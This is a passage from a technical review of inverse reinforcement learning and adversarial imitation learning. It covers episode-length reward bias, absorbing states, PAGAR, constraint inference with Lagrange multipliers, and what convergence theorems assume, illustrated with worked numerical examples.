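| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With only one training environment, learning a reward worked less well than copying the expert's actions. GAIL did worst, as one would expect if its discriminator had lost the information a new policy needs. Skipping the first phase improved the top method's second figure to 12.6, but the guarantee then doesn't apply.

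In a further test with 100 mazes, the learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes with no solution. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which reveals that all reachable squares are worth the same. Without the first phase, 20 demonstrations gave as good a reward as 100 from mazes taken in turn. These tests used small environments that the computer could solve exactly and assumed an expert who is optimal for a known level of randomness. Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

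### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

The examples so far compare policies that collect rewards for the same length of time. In many tasks, however, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or falls over, and standard implementations assign zero reward after that. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this biases adversarial imitation, because the sign of the reward then determines whether longer episodes earn more or less total reward.

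GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Suppose a learner reaches the goal in ten steps and imitates the expert so well that D is one half throughout. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total is

0.693 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 6.6

A learner that circles forever at D = 0.1 gets only 0.105 per step, but its total is 0.105/0.01, or about 10.5, which is more than it would earn by succeeding in ten steps. Any endless loop with D above about 0.064 beats the ten-step success.

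Kostrikov and colleagues give a smaller example with an ideal discriminator. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The backward step earns nothing because the expert never takes it, but it lets the learner repeat the first step. With natural logarithms, the learner's route earns about 2.44 and the expert's earns 1.78.

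The alternative reward, log D, has the opposite problem because it is never positive. A walking robot that matches the expert perfectly gets −0.69 per step, or −69 in total if it walks forever with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that falls on its first step, with D = 0.01, gets −4.6 and the episode ends, so falling earns a higher return than walking. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained policy from the expert. Ending the episode quickly may therefore give the highest return.

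A bias can also help by accident. On the hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of one half. Without using any demonstrations, the policy still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

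### Absorbing states

The theory of occupancy matching counts visits over an endless future, so code that stops at the end of the episode leaves part of the behaviour out. Kostrikov and colleagues restore it with an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They add this state to both the expert's and the learner's data, marked with an extra input, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. The return from the final step T becomes

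R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr_abs/(1 − γ)

where r_abs is the learned reward in the absorbing state. If D is one half there too, the ten-step success now totals 69 instead of 6.6, far more than the 10.5 from looping. The remedy also works for log D. An expert walker rarely falls, so D is low in the absorbing state that follows a fall. At D = 0.01, falling would total about −460, much worse than −69 for walking.

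Using the formula directly was much less stable than training on examples of the absorbing state. With those examples, the method learned two simulated robot arm tasks from people's demonstrations in virtual reality: reaching for a block and pushing one block next to another. Without the absorbing-state examples, GAIL's usual reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

Making every episode equally long also removes the bias. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* fixes the length at 1,000 steps for its robot tasks, but not for the MinAtar games, where a fixed length made performance much worse.

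### A reward that fits the expert but fails the task

Even when episodes are handled correctly, the reward that best fits the demonstrations may be wrong for the task. *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) defines a reward as aligned with a task if every policy with a high enough total reward succeeds and every policy with a low enough total reward fails. Under this definition, a reward learned from the expert is misaligned exactly when the policy that maximizes it fails.

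In one example, a policy must visit each of two states, s₂ and s₆, with probability at least one half within five steps. This requires choosing a certain first action between 50 and about 70 percent of the time. Each candidate reward is a weighted average of two rewards, one that gives a point for being in s₂ and one that gives a point for being in s₆. Maximum-entropy IRL puts all the weight on s₂, because this gives the expert the best score relative to other policies. The best policy for that reward always chooses the same first action and reaches s₆ less than a quarter of the time, short of the required half.

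The proposed remedy, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), keeps every reward that fits the expert reasonably well. For each such reward r, it compares the policy it is training, the protagonist, with the best policy for r, the antagonist. The difference is the protagonist's regret:

Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of U(π′, r) − U(π, r)

where U is the expected total reward. PAGAR looks for the policy whose largest regret over all the candidate rewards is smallest. If one candidate paid a point for reaching s₂, another paid a point for s₆, and a policy could reach only one of them per episode, the answer would be to go to each half the time.

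Regret also removes some of the ambiguity described earlier. Under a reward of zero, every policy has zero regret, so that reward has no influence on the result. Shaping adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels out. The cancellation holds only within one environment, so PAGAR does not make a shaped reward safe to use in another.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. The candidates must include an aligned reward, and some policy must do nearly as well as possible under all of them, which no policy could do if the set contained both a reward and its negative. Under aligned rewards, the gap between successful and failing policies must also be larger than the differences within either group. The size of the set depends on a threshold for how well a reward must fit the expert. If the threshold is too strict, only the misaligned reward remains, and if it is too loose, no policy does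 well under all the candidates. In the example, IRL's best fit scores about 2.8, and PAGAR succeeds once the threshold is below 1.1.

The example also favours PAGAR because the task needs a mixture of choices, whereas an ordinary discounted reward always has an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice in each state. A later version, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024), replaces the division into success and failure with a set of acceptable policies. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set of rewards and adjusting it based on the results. Someone must then be able to judge whether the policy performs the task, and the demonstrations alone don't provide that information.

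The practical version of PAGAR adds a second policy to the usual pair of networks. The tests used small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the area in front of it and must, for example, find a key and open a door. With ten demonstrations, adding PAGAR to GAIL or to a variant called VAIL produced good policies from less experience. PAGAR also helped when the demonstrations came from a simpler maze than the one the policy trained in.

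On robot tasks, PAGAR mostly sped up learning. In the 2023 version, it matched GAIL and VAIL on the half-cheetah in half as many iterations. The 2024 version also combined PAGAR with RECOIL, a method that learns from stored data. Over four seeds, the half-cheetah score rose from 80.8 to 92.9 and its standard deviation fell from 17.6 to 0.1, while the walker's score stayed at 108.4. None of these gains shows that a misaligned reward had limited the other methods, because PAGAR's second policy also gives the reward step more varied data, which could explain them.

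## Constraint inference and its third level of optimization

A learned reward mixes what the expert wanted with what the expert avoided. Constraint inference separates the two by taking the reward as known. An engineer can often write down the goal of a task, such as reaching an address quickly, but not everything a careful driver would refuse to do on the way. The method assumes that the expert earns as much reward as possible while keeping the total of some unknown cost c within a limit δ:

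maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

High-reward behaviour that the expert avoids, like the hurried commuter's use of the empty hard shoulder, is then evidence of a prohibition.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard constraints, which set the limit at the lowest possible cost (usually zero), from soft constraints, which allow some runs to exceed the limit if the average does not. They illustrate constraint inference with a grid on which the program first takes the shortest path to the goal, while the expert makes a detour. The algorithm forbids a region on the program's path that the expert never entered, and the program finds the next-best path. This repeats until the two paths agree.

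### The constraint-learning game

Kim and colleagues turn this procedure into a game. They look for the policy with the highest reward among those at least as safe as the expert under every candidate constraint:

min over π:  J(expert, r) − J(π, r),  subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(expert, c) for every candidate c

The condition is an inequality, so the policy may be safer than the expert and may also earn more. The standard way to handle such a condition is to move it into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on excess cost:

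min over π, max over λ ≥ 0:  J(expert, r) − J(π, r) + λ · max over c [J(π, c) − J(expert, c)]

J is a sum over visits, so the reward and cost terms combine. Moving the policy to the innermost position then gives three levels:

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π:  J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

This is the same return gap, but the reward is now the known part minus the cost c multiplied by λ. The change of order is valid if the learner chooses occupancy measures directly and the candidate constraints form a convex set, because the objective depends on λ and c only through their product and is linear in that product.

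The algorithm has one loop for each level:

1. The inner loop trains a policy on the reward r − λc, with λ and c fixed.
2. The middle loop measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier, λ ← max(0, λ + η(J(π, c) − δ)), where δ is the expert's own cost under c. It returns a random choice among all the policies it has trained.
3. The outer loop picks the constraint that charges the policies returned so far the most, on average, relative to the expert. A penalty discourages extreme choices.

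Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint found during training leads to a policy that gets as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. They use validation data to choose among the candidates.

Three loops take a lot of computation. For one task with a simulated ant, they use ten constraint updates with a million simulation steps each. At the start of training, the expert's cost under a poor initial constraint can be so low that the limit prevents the policy from learning anything, so they begin with a looser limit and tighten it gradually.

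### A multiplier that never settles

The middle loop can fail even when the constraint is correct. Suppose a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses the risky action half the time.

With the multiplier included, the risky action is worth 1 − λ and the safe one is worth zero. The trained policy therefore always takes the risk when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. With η = 0.2 and λ = 0.95, the policy takes the risk every time, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, and λ rises to 1.05. The next policy never takes the risk, and λ falls back to 0.95. Half of the policies incur twice the permitted cost, and the other half earn nothing. A smaller η narrows the swings in the multiplier but not in the policy, as with the reward learner in the earlier two-action problem.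 Even at λ = 1, the multiplier does not determine which policy is learned, because every policy is then optimal.

Only the average policy is correct, and only after many updates. If λ starts at zero, the first ten policies all take the risk, and after 100 updates the average cost is still 0.55.

The expert takes the risk half the time, so the outer loop correctly finds almost no difference between the expert and the average policy. But a programmer might pass the outer loop only the latest policy, because that is simpler than storing all of them. If that policy always takes the risk, the outer loop penalizes the risky action. If it never does, the outer loop penalizes the safe action, because the policy chooses it more often than the expert does.

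Kim and colleagues use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control for the multiplier λ because the plain update tends to oscillate and to break the constraint during training. The plain update has only the integral term, since λ is a running sum of past excess costs. PID control adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing.

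The proportional term works as damping. Suppose the policy learns gradually, with the log-odds of taking the risk changing at the rate 1 − λ, and let λ be the accumulated excess plus K times the current excess. Near the solution, the eigenvalues are

−K/8 ± √(K²/64 − ¼)

For K = 0 the eigenvalues are ±i/2, which gives the same endless rotation as the Dirac-GAN. Any positive K damps the rotation, and with K = 1 the swings shrink to about a fifth of their size with each full turn. The damping works only if the policy responds smoothly. If the inner loop finds the exact optimum each time, without an entropy bonus, it still returns a policy that is all risk or all safety.

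### Forbidding whatever the expert did not do

Even if all the inner loops work perfectly, the entropy bonus can make the learned constraint useless. The outer objective multiplies the cost of each state-action pair by the policy's visits minus the expert's. A policy with an entropy bonus occasionally visits every reachable state, so this difference is positive wherever the expert never went, and raising the cost there always improves the objective. Kim and colleagues point out that the resulting constraint forbids everything the expert did not do, whether or not it was unsafe.

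In the commuter example, the learned constraint forbids the side street to the school as strongly as it forbids the hard shoulder. The trained policy still matches the commuter on the way to work, so the error appears only when someone reuses the constraint for the school run.

Methods that choose the constraint by maximum likelihood have the same bias. Let p be the probability that the current model assigns to paths through some cell that no expert visited. Forbidding the cell removes those paths and makes all the others more probable, so the log-likelihood of n demonstrations rises by

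−n log(1 − p)

This gain is never negative, so likelihood alone gives no reason to allow an unvisited cell. However, the gain is larger when the model gave the cell a higher probability of being visited. If two routes are equally good and ten experts all take the same one, p is 0.5 and forbidding the other gains 6.9. If the unused route is so poor that p is 0.007, the gain is 0.07. A threshold between these values would forbid the unused route in the first case and allow it in the second. It could still mistake a strong habit for a prohibition when experts act more consistently than the model predicts.

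*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold. Its algorithm received 20 unlabelled paths across a six-by-six grid. Half came from experts who preferred grass and half from experts who preferred rocks, and water was off limits to both. The algorithm correctly forbade the water, but it also forbade several harmless cells that neither group had visited.

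*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern with four algorithms on seven-by-seven grids. Most of the algorithms produced policies that matched the expert well, yet in most settings the inferred forbidden region was larger than the true one. Two of the algorithms penalized the size of the constraint, but this had little effect.

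### Demonstrations of several tasks

A parent who drives to the school shows that the side street is allowed. Kim and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations of K tasks that have different rewards but share one constraint, and they add up the games:

max over c, then Σₖ max over λₖ ≥ 0, min over πₖ:  J(expertₖ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc)

Each task has its own policy and multiplier, but all the tasks share one constraint. A cost on the side street now raises the objective only if the policies together use that street more than the experts do.

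They also ask when such data would fully determine the constraint. If the limit is zero and costs can be negative, any expert who would earn more without the constraint has a total cost of exactly zero. Each expert's occupancy measure can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. The points for all such experts lie on a flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the true constraint. Their lemma requires as many distinct, optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. Each must be one who would earn more without the constraint, and none can be a mixture of the others. For a maze with 100 cells and four moves, the lemma requires 400 experts.

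Even this does not make the direction unique. The lemma uses differences between occupancy measures, which all have the same total, so the differences are also perpendicular to a constraint that assigns every pair the same cost. Using the fact that each expert's total cost is zero would rule out this uniform constraint. In the example with the risky and safe actions, there are two pairs but only one policy meets the limit exactly, so the two required experts cannot exist.

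Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal. Their alternative theorem assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint nearly matches the expert's safety and reward, on average over new tasks. The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the permitted error.

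In their experiments, a single task was enough when the set of candidates was very small. The simulated ant had to stay on one side of a line or below a certain speed, and the learned constraint could only be a linear function of position or speed. Such a function cannot trace the expert's path. The comparison method is their version of an earlier approach, which estimates the constraint once and does not iterate:

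| Task and method | Error in the constraint | Reward relative to expert | Cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, after 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, comparison method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed, after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, after 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, comparison method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

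Ten rounds recovered both constraints almost exactly, although the final policy on the speed task still had a slightly higher cost than the expert.

The multi-task test used a maze whose walls the ant could walk through at a cost of one per step. The constraint was a neural network, and the data covered ten goals. When trained on one task, the network learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the policies matched the experts' reward and cost after one round. However, a planner chose the route on a ten-by-ten grid, and controllers trained in advance moved the ant from cell to cell. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the multi-task remedy but little evidence that three levels of neural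 network training would be stable.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint, much as the active method in the previous section selects environments.

### Tests on robots and highways

The main part of the 2022 benchmark has five simulated robots, each with a forbidden region, and two highway driving tasks built from recorded German traffic. Liu and colleagues compared a version of GAIL that adds a penalty to the reward (GACL), a plain classifier (BC2L), a maximum-entropy method (MECL) and a method that learns a distribution over constraints (VICRL). All except GACL use a multiplier. These are the percentages of test runs that broke the true constraint:

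| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Driving, speed limit | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Driving, distance to other cars | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

A low violation rate may only mean that the policy does very little. On the walker, GACL never broke the constraint but earned 28 points, while MECL earned 127 before any violation. In the driving tasks, GACL had the fewest violations, but its car left the road far more often than the other methods' cars did.

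Experts also make mistakes, so Liu and colleagues added violations to 20, 50 or 80 percent of the half-cheetah demonstrations. The policies broke the constraint more often as the percentage rose, especially with GACL and BC2L. MECL performed best but got much worse at 80 percent. This is expected of any method that assumes the states an expert visits are safe.

They also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally tolerated noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01 but not 0.1. Moderate noise reduced violations for MECL and BC2L because it led to stricter constraints. A method can therefore have a lower violation rate even though the constraint it learned is less accurate.

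Liu and colleagues list sensitivity to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate as a limitation, though the benchmark did not vary these settings. They warn that even a correct constraint may not lead to the expert's policy, which makes training erratic. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) provide some direct evidence in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the three-level method with soft actor-critic as the policy algorithm and tried six combinations of learning rates for the multiplier and the constraint, none of which worked consistently on all five robots.

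### Whether the third level is needed

Hugessen and colleagues propose to remove the multiplier altogether. Their theorem applies when the set of candidate constraints is a convex cone, which means in particular that every positive multiple of a candidate is also a candidate. The proof is short. Setting λ = 1 in the three-level game gives the two-level game

max over c, min over π:  J(expert, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

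so the two-level game cannot have the higher value. Conversely, any priced cost λc in the three-level game is itself a candidate in the two-level game, so the values are equal. What remains is ordinary reward learning with part of the reward fixed.

The reduction removes a loop but not the cause of the oscillation. In the risky-and-safe example, the learned cost of the risky action rises when the policy takes the risk more often than the expert does, and falls when the policy takes it less often. This is the same update as the multiplier's, so the cost now oscillates around 1. The cone also has no upper bound, whereas Kim and colleagues' guarantee requires a bounded set. Hugessen and colleagues reply that large neural networks do not meet the conditions of that guarantee anyway.

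In tests on the benchmark's five robots, with five random seeds each, the basic two-level method violated the constraint less often than MECL, a statistically significant difference on three of the four summary measures. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. Most of the improvement came from replacing a hard cap on the cost with a penalty on costs in states the expert visited.

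The comparison does not isolate the multiplier's effect. The two-level method used soft actor-critic and MECL used PPO, and results varied widely between seeds. Hugessen and colleagues therefore conclude only that the simpler method can be competitive. Their results do weaken one argument for the multiplier, that it makes learning more robust to bad demonstrations. When 20, 50 or 80 percent of the half-cheetah demonstrations contained violations, both methods had violation rates near zero. The two-level method earned more reward, but the difference was significant only at 20 percent.

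*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs in theory. Its upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the three-level method by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Upper bounds may be loose, so the real difference could be much smaller.

They also show that a fixed penalty can fail in a new setting. Suppose the two-level method has learned a penalty of 1 for the risky action, and in a new task that action earns 3. The penalized reward is 2, so the policy always takes the risky action. With a constraint, the multiplier would rise to 3 and hold the average cost at the limit. But Hugessen and colleagues had already recommended using the learned cost as a constraint in new tasks, with a newly trained multiplier. The two papers are therefore compatible,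 because the multiplier may be unnecessary while learning the constraint but is still needed when reusing it.

Other methods keep multipliers but find them differently. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, use dual gradient descent, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers, and they describe the training as stable. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, replace the adversarial game with a search for the constraint under which the demonstrations come closest to satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations and inequalities that describe a constrained optimum. This approach depends on near-optimal demonstrations.

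### What a learned constraint represents

Even a constraint learned from complete data may not be the one the expert had in mind. A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree must also avoid being two metres from it at full speed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, where the crash has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which a crash is inevitable. Any policy that never crashes also stays out of the tube. Forbidding the failure set therefore leads to the same best policies as forbidding the whole tube, and safe demonstrations cannot be used to determine which constraint the expert had in mind.

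They prove that one exact round of constraint learning recovers the tube. The best classifier assigns each state the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's visits to the expert's, which is infinite wherever the policy goes and the expert never does. The same mechanism produces overcautious constraints, but it gives the right answer here because the theorem assumes the expert also has an entropy bonus and so visits every state from which a crash is avoidable. With a limited number of recordings, some safe states remain unvisited and look forbidden.

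Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to get around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could steer and change speed about twice as strongly as the other. They first computed the true tubes numerically, then trained the multi-task method on about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger one. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

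A constraint learned from one vehicle may therefore be wrong for another, just as AIRL's unrestricted reward depends on the environment in which it was learned. An agile car that uses a clumsy car's constraint keeps too far away from the obstacle. The reverse transfer, from a moderately agile car to a clumsy one, is not overcautious if the clumsy car can do nothing that the other cannot, because it will then also crash from every state in the other car's tube. Qadri and colleagues nevertheless say that this transfer can be overcautious. They suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids, which would approximate the failure set, but they did not test this.

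The tube is more useful than the failure set for some purposes, such as learning control barrier functions. A control barrier function describes a set of states within which a controller can always keep a system safe, and engineers use it to override dangerous actions. A function that allowed every state outside the failure set would intervene too late. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains these functions using the multi-task game.

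## What the convergence theorems assume and deliver

Reward learning converges according to several theorems, yet training still cycles and breaks down in practice. Most of this apparent conflict arises because "converges" means different things in different theorems. It can mean that the gradients become small, that the policy reaches the best attainable value, that the iterates are good on average, that at least one iterate is good, or that no step makes the result worse. Few of the theorems cover the last policy and the last reward, which are what a user has when training stops.

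### Small gradients

A small gradient can occur far from any solution. In the example of choosing between left and right, suppose the expert goes left half the time. The learned reward for going left is w, with a penalty of w²/2 on large rewards and no entropy bonus. If the reward learner always responds optimally, the policy minimizes ½(½ − p)², where p is its probability of going left. Suppose the policy sets p through its log-odds, which have reached 10. It then goes left 99.995 percent of the time, about as far from the expert as possible. The slope of its objective with respect to the log-odds is still only 0.00002, so the policy has nearly converged by the standard of a theorem that only bounds the gradient.

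Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove convergence for GAIL when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and training uses the alternating stochastic gradient steps common in practice. Training approaches a stationary point at a sublinear rate, meaning that the error shrinks like a power of the number of steps rather than by a constant factor per step. The bound applies to the best iterate of the run.

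The same paper bounds the error from having limited demonstrations. If a policy's worst-case return gap on the demonstrations is within ε of the smallest possible, its gap to the expert's true behaviour exceeds the smallest possible by at most ε plus a term that shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. But this result assumes the policy is close to the global optimum, and the convergence theorem provides only a stationary point, so the two theorems do not combine into a guarantee for the whole procedure.

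*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, also covers neural-network rewards. In each round, the algorithm evaluates the current policy exactly, improves it once, and takes one gradient step on the reward. The size of the reward step is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the total number of rounds and must be fixed in advance.

The policy stays close to its best response if the reward step is small enough. Each round multiplies the policy's error by at most the discount factor γ, then adds an amount proportional to the latest change in the reward. With γ = 0.99, these additions accumulate to at most 100 times the effect of a single reward step.

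The squared gradient, averaged over the run, is then of order 1/√K, so making the typical gradient ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. An average squared gradient of 0.01 could mean a gradient of 0.1 in every round, or a gradient of 1 in one round out of a hundred and zero in the rest, and that one round could be the last. The user could keep the iterate with the smallest gradient, but measuring that gradient exactly requires the optimal policy for each reward. Kim and colleagues' theorem on constraint learning has a similar gap, since it shows only that some constraint found during training is good.

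Zeng and colleagues get a stronger result when the reward is linear. The expert's log-likelihood is then concave in the reward parameters, so every stationary point is a global optimum. However, an optimum may not exist. If the expert always goes left and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the log-likelihood is log σ(w), which keeps rising as w grows. The gradient goes to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the reward grows without limit.

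### Global optima

The strongest conclusion comes from the most restricted setting. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, study GAIL for a linear system whose cost is quadratic in the state x and the action u:

next x = Ax + Bu,  cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu,  policy u = −Kx

The learner adjusts the matrix K, and the reward player adjusts Q and R. A strongly convex penalty on Q and R makes the solution unique. If the initial policy keeps the system stable and the steps are small enough, alternating gradient steps converge to that solution, and the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. The guarantee applies to the last iterate and, unlike C-GAIL's theorem, does not require training to start near the solution.

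Many costs can explain the same expert, and the penalty, not the data, also determines which one training finds. The penalty can also change the learner's policy. If the solution lies inside the permitted range of costs, the gap between the learner's and the expert's statistics equals the slope of the penalty at that solution, so the learner matches the expert exactly only if that slope is zero.

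The theorem permits only tiny steps, even in an easy case. Take a one-dimensional system with next x = 0.9x + u, a starting variance of 1 and cost weights between 1 and 2. Suppose the expert is optimal when both weights are 1, the learner starts from u = −0.4x, and the slope of the penalty is at most 0.1. The theorem's conditions then limit the policy's step size to about 0.000005 and the reward's to about 0.0000001. Reaching the expert's policy, u = −0.54x, takes at least tens of thousands of steps.

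*When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) extends global convergence to any decision process with finitely many states and actions. Its algorithms take many reward steps for each policy step, so the reward is the inner problem, as in GAIL's formula. The objective must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with downward curvature of at least μ. After T policy steps, the gap to the optimal value is of order 1/√T for most of the policy updates in the paper, and about 1/T for trust region policy optimization with a regularized objective.

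General theory guarantees only convergence to a stationary point for such games, because the policy's part of the problem is not convex. Guan and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by using the structure of reinforcement learning, where several policy gradient methods are known to find the best policy for a fixed reward. They also describe earlier work on very wide neural networks that proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on what the networks can represent.

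The optimum here is that of the penalized game. A policy within ε of it has a return gap of at most ε plus the largest value of the penalty, under any candidate reward. If the penalty is (μ/2)‖α‖², with μ = 0.1 and reward parameters α of length up to 10, this bound is 5 + ε, however long training lasts.

This bound is too pessimistic for linear rewards. The inequality also holds for a scaled-down copy of each reward, and scaling down shrinks the penalty faster than the return gap. Choosing the best scale gives a return gap of at most √(2με) per unit of the reward's length. At ε = 0.001, the bound for the longest reward drops from about 5 to 0.14, and it goes to zero with further training.

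### Two recent bilevel theorems

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) learns a reward entirely from stored data. The inner step uses conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The outer step revises the reward to fit those values. Park proves that alternating the two steps converges to a unique reward.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they already contain nearly all of it. They include the assumption that a full round is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two rewards closer together by at least a fixed factor. The Banach fixed-point theorem then immediately gives a unique fixed point.

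The algorithm does not satisfy this assumption for ordinary reward networks. If every reward increases by a constant c, every value increases by c/(1 − γ), and the outer step turns this back into an increase of c. Two rewards that differ by a constant therefore stay the same distance apart after every round. A network whose last layer has an adjustable offset can represent such pairs, so its fixed point cannot be unique. Without the conservative penalty the problem is worse, because the outer step of an exact round then recovers the reward the round started from.

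The analysis also assumes that the outer step maximizes the expert's likelihood while holding the values fixed. As Park points out, that likelihood does not depend on the reward parameters, so its gradient is zero. The algorithm uses a regression instead, which the proof does not analyse. Under a second theorem, the expert is optimal for the learned reward without an entropy bonus. This cannot hold for the commuter in the lorry example, who sometimes overtakes even though waiting has the higher value in the assumed model.

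In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the learner interacts with the expert, as a car does with a pedestrian at a crossing. The inner problem infers the expert's reward from these interactions, and the outer problem improves the learner's return. After K outer rounds, the average squared hypergradient is of order 1/√K. The number of inner steps per round grows slowly, reaching only five after 10,000 rounds.

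The theorem formally assumes that the rewards can be differentiated four times, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation. The method also needs a strongly convex inner problem. Mao and colleagues justify this by saying the negative log-likelihood is convex, but Zeng and colleagues' result supports that claim only for linear rewards and a single decision-maker.

The inverse Hessian poses a further problem, because the algorithm estimates the Hessian from the change in a gradient along one random direction. This produces a rank-one matrix, which has no inverse when there are two or more parameters. Averaging over many directions would help, but would lose much of the computational saving. In the experiments, the method still came within about 6 percent of methods that had the true rewards or demonstrations based on them.

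### Trust Region Reward Optimization

None of these theorems rules out a bad step. Chen and colleagues (2025) propose Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), which aims to prevent bad steps by raising G(x), the expert's log-likelihood under the best policy for reward parameters x, at every step.

Evaluating G at a new x requires training a new policy. TRRO instead uses a surrogate that keeps the old policy:

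S(x) = J(expert, r_x) − J(π_old, r_x) − H(π_old)

Here r_x is the reward with parameters x, and π_old is the optimal policy for the current parameters, x_old. Under r_x, π_old can do no better than the optimal policy for r_x, so S(x) is never below G(x). At x_old the two functions have the same value and slope.

An increase in S might therefore overstate the increase in G. TRRO limits the error with a lower bound:

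G(x) ≥ S(x) − C · ε(x)

where ε(x) is the largest change in the reward at any state-action pair. With A actions and rewards between −R and R, the constant is

C = 2A/(1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)AR + (2 + γ − γ²)A log A]/(1 − γ)⁴

TRRO picks the x that maximizes the right-hand side of the bound. At x_old the change ε is zero, so the right-hand side equals G(x_old). The maximum is therefore at least G(x_old), and G at the new x is at least as large as the maximum, so the expert's likelihood cannot fall.

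This argument holds only if the old policy is exactly optimal. If the policy is only partly trained, S(x_old) exceeds G(x_old) by the policy's shortfall, so the bound fails at the starting point. A step that appears to raise the likelihood may then lower it.

A more basic problem is that the exact procedure never changes the reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, S can rise by at most ε times the total difference between the expert's visits and the policy's. That total is at most 2/(1 − γ), whereas C is always larger than 2A/(1 − γ)². The penalty therefore outweighs any possible gain, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged, which is why the likelihood never falls.

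Chen and colleagues (2025) say in a footnote that the search needs a wider range if the bound has a local maximum at the current reward. A wider range would not help, because the current reward is always the global maximum. For CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, they calculate that C is about 111,374. The largest possible gain per unit of reward change is 20.

A penalty proportional to the square of the change would repair the idea and allow progress, because S and G have the same slope at x_old and so differ only by a second-order term. Suppose the expert goes left 80 percent of the time, the entropy bonus has weight 1, and the learned reward for going left starts at w = 0. The surrogate rises by 0.3w, and the true likelihood falls short of it by at most w²/8. The difference, 0.3w − w²/8, is largest at w = 1.2, and the next policy then goes left 77 percent of the time.

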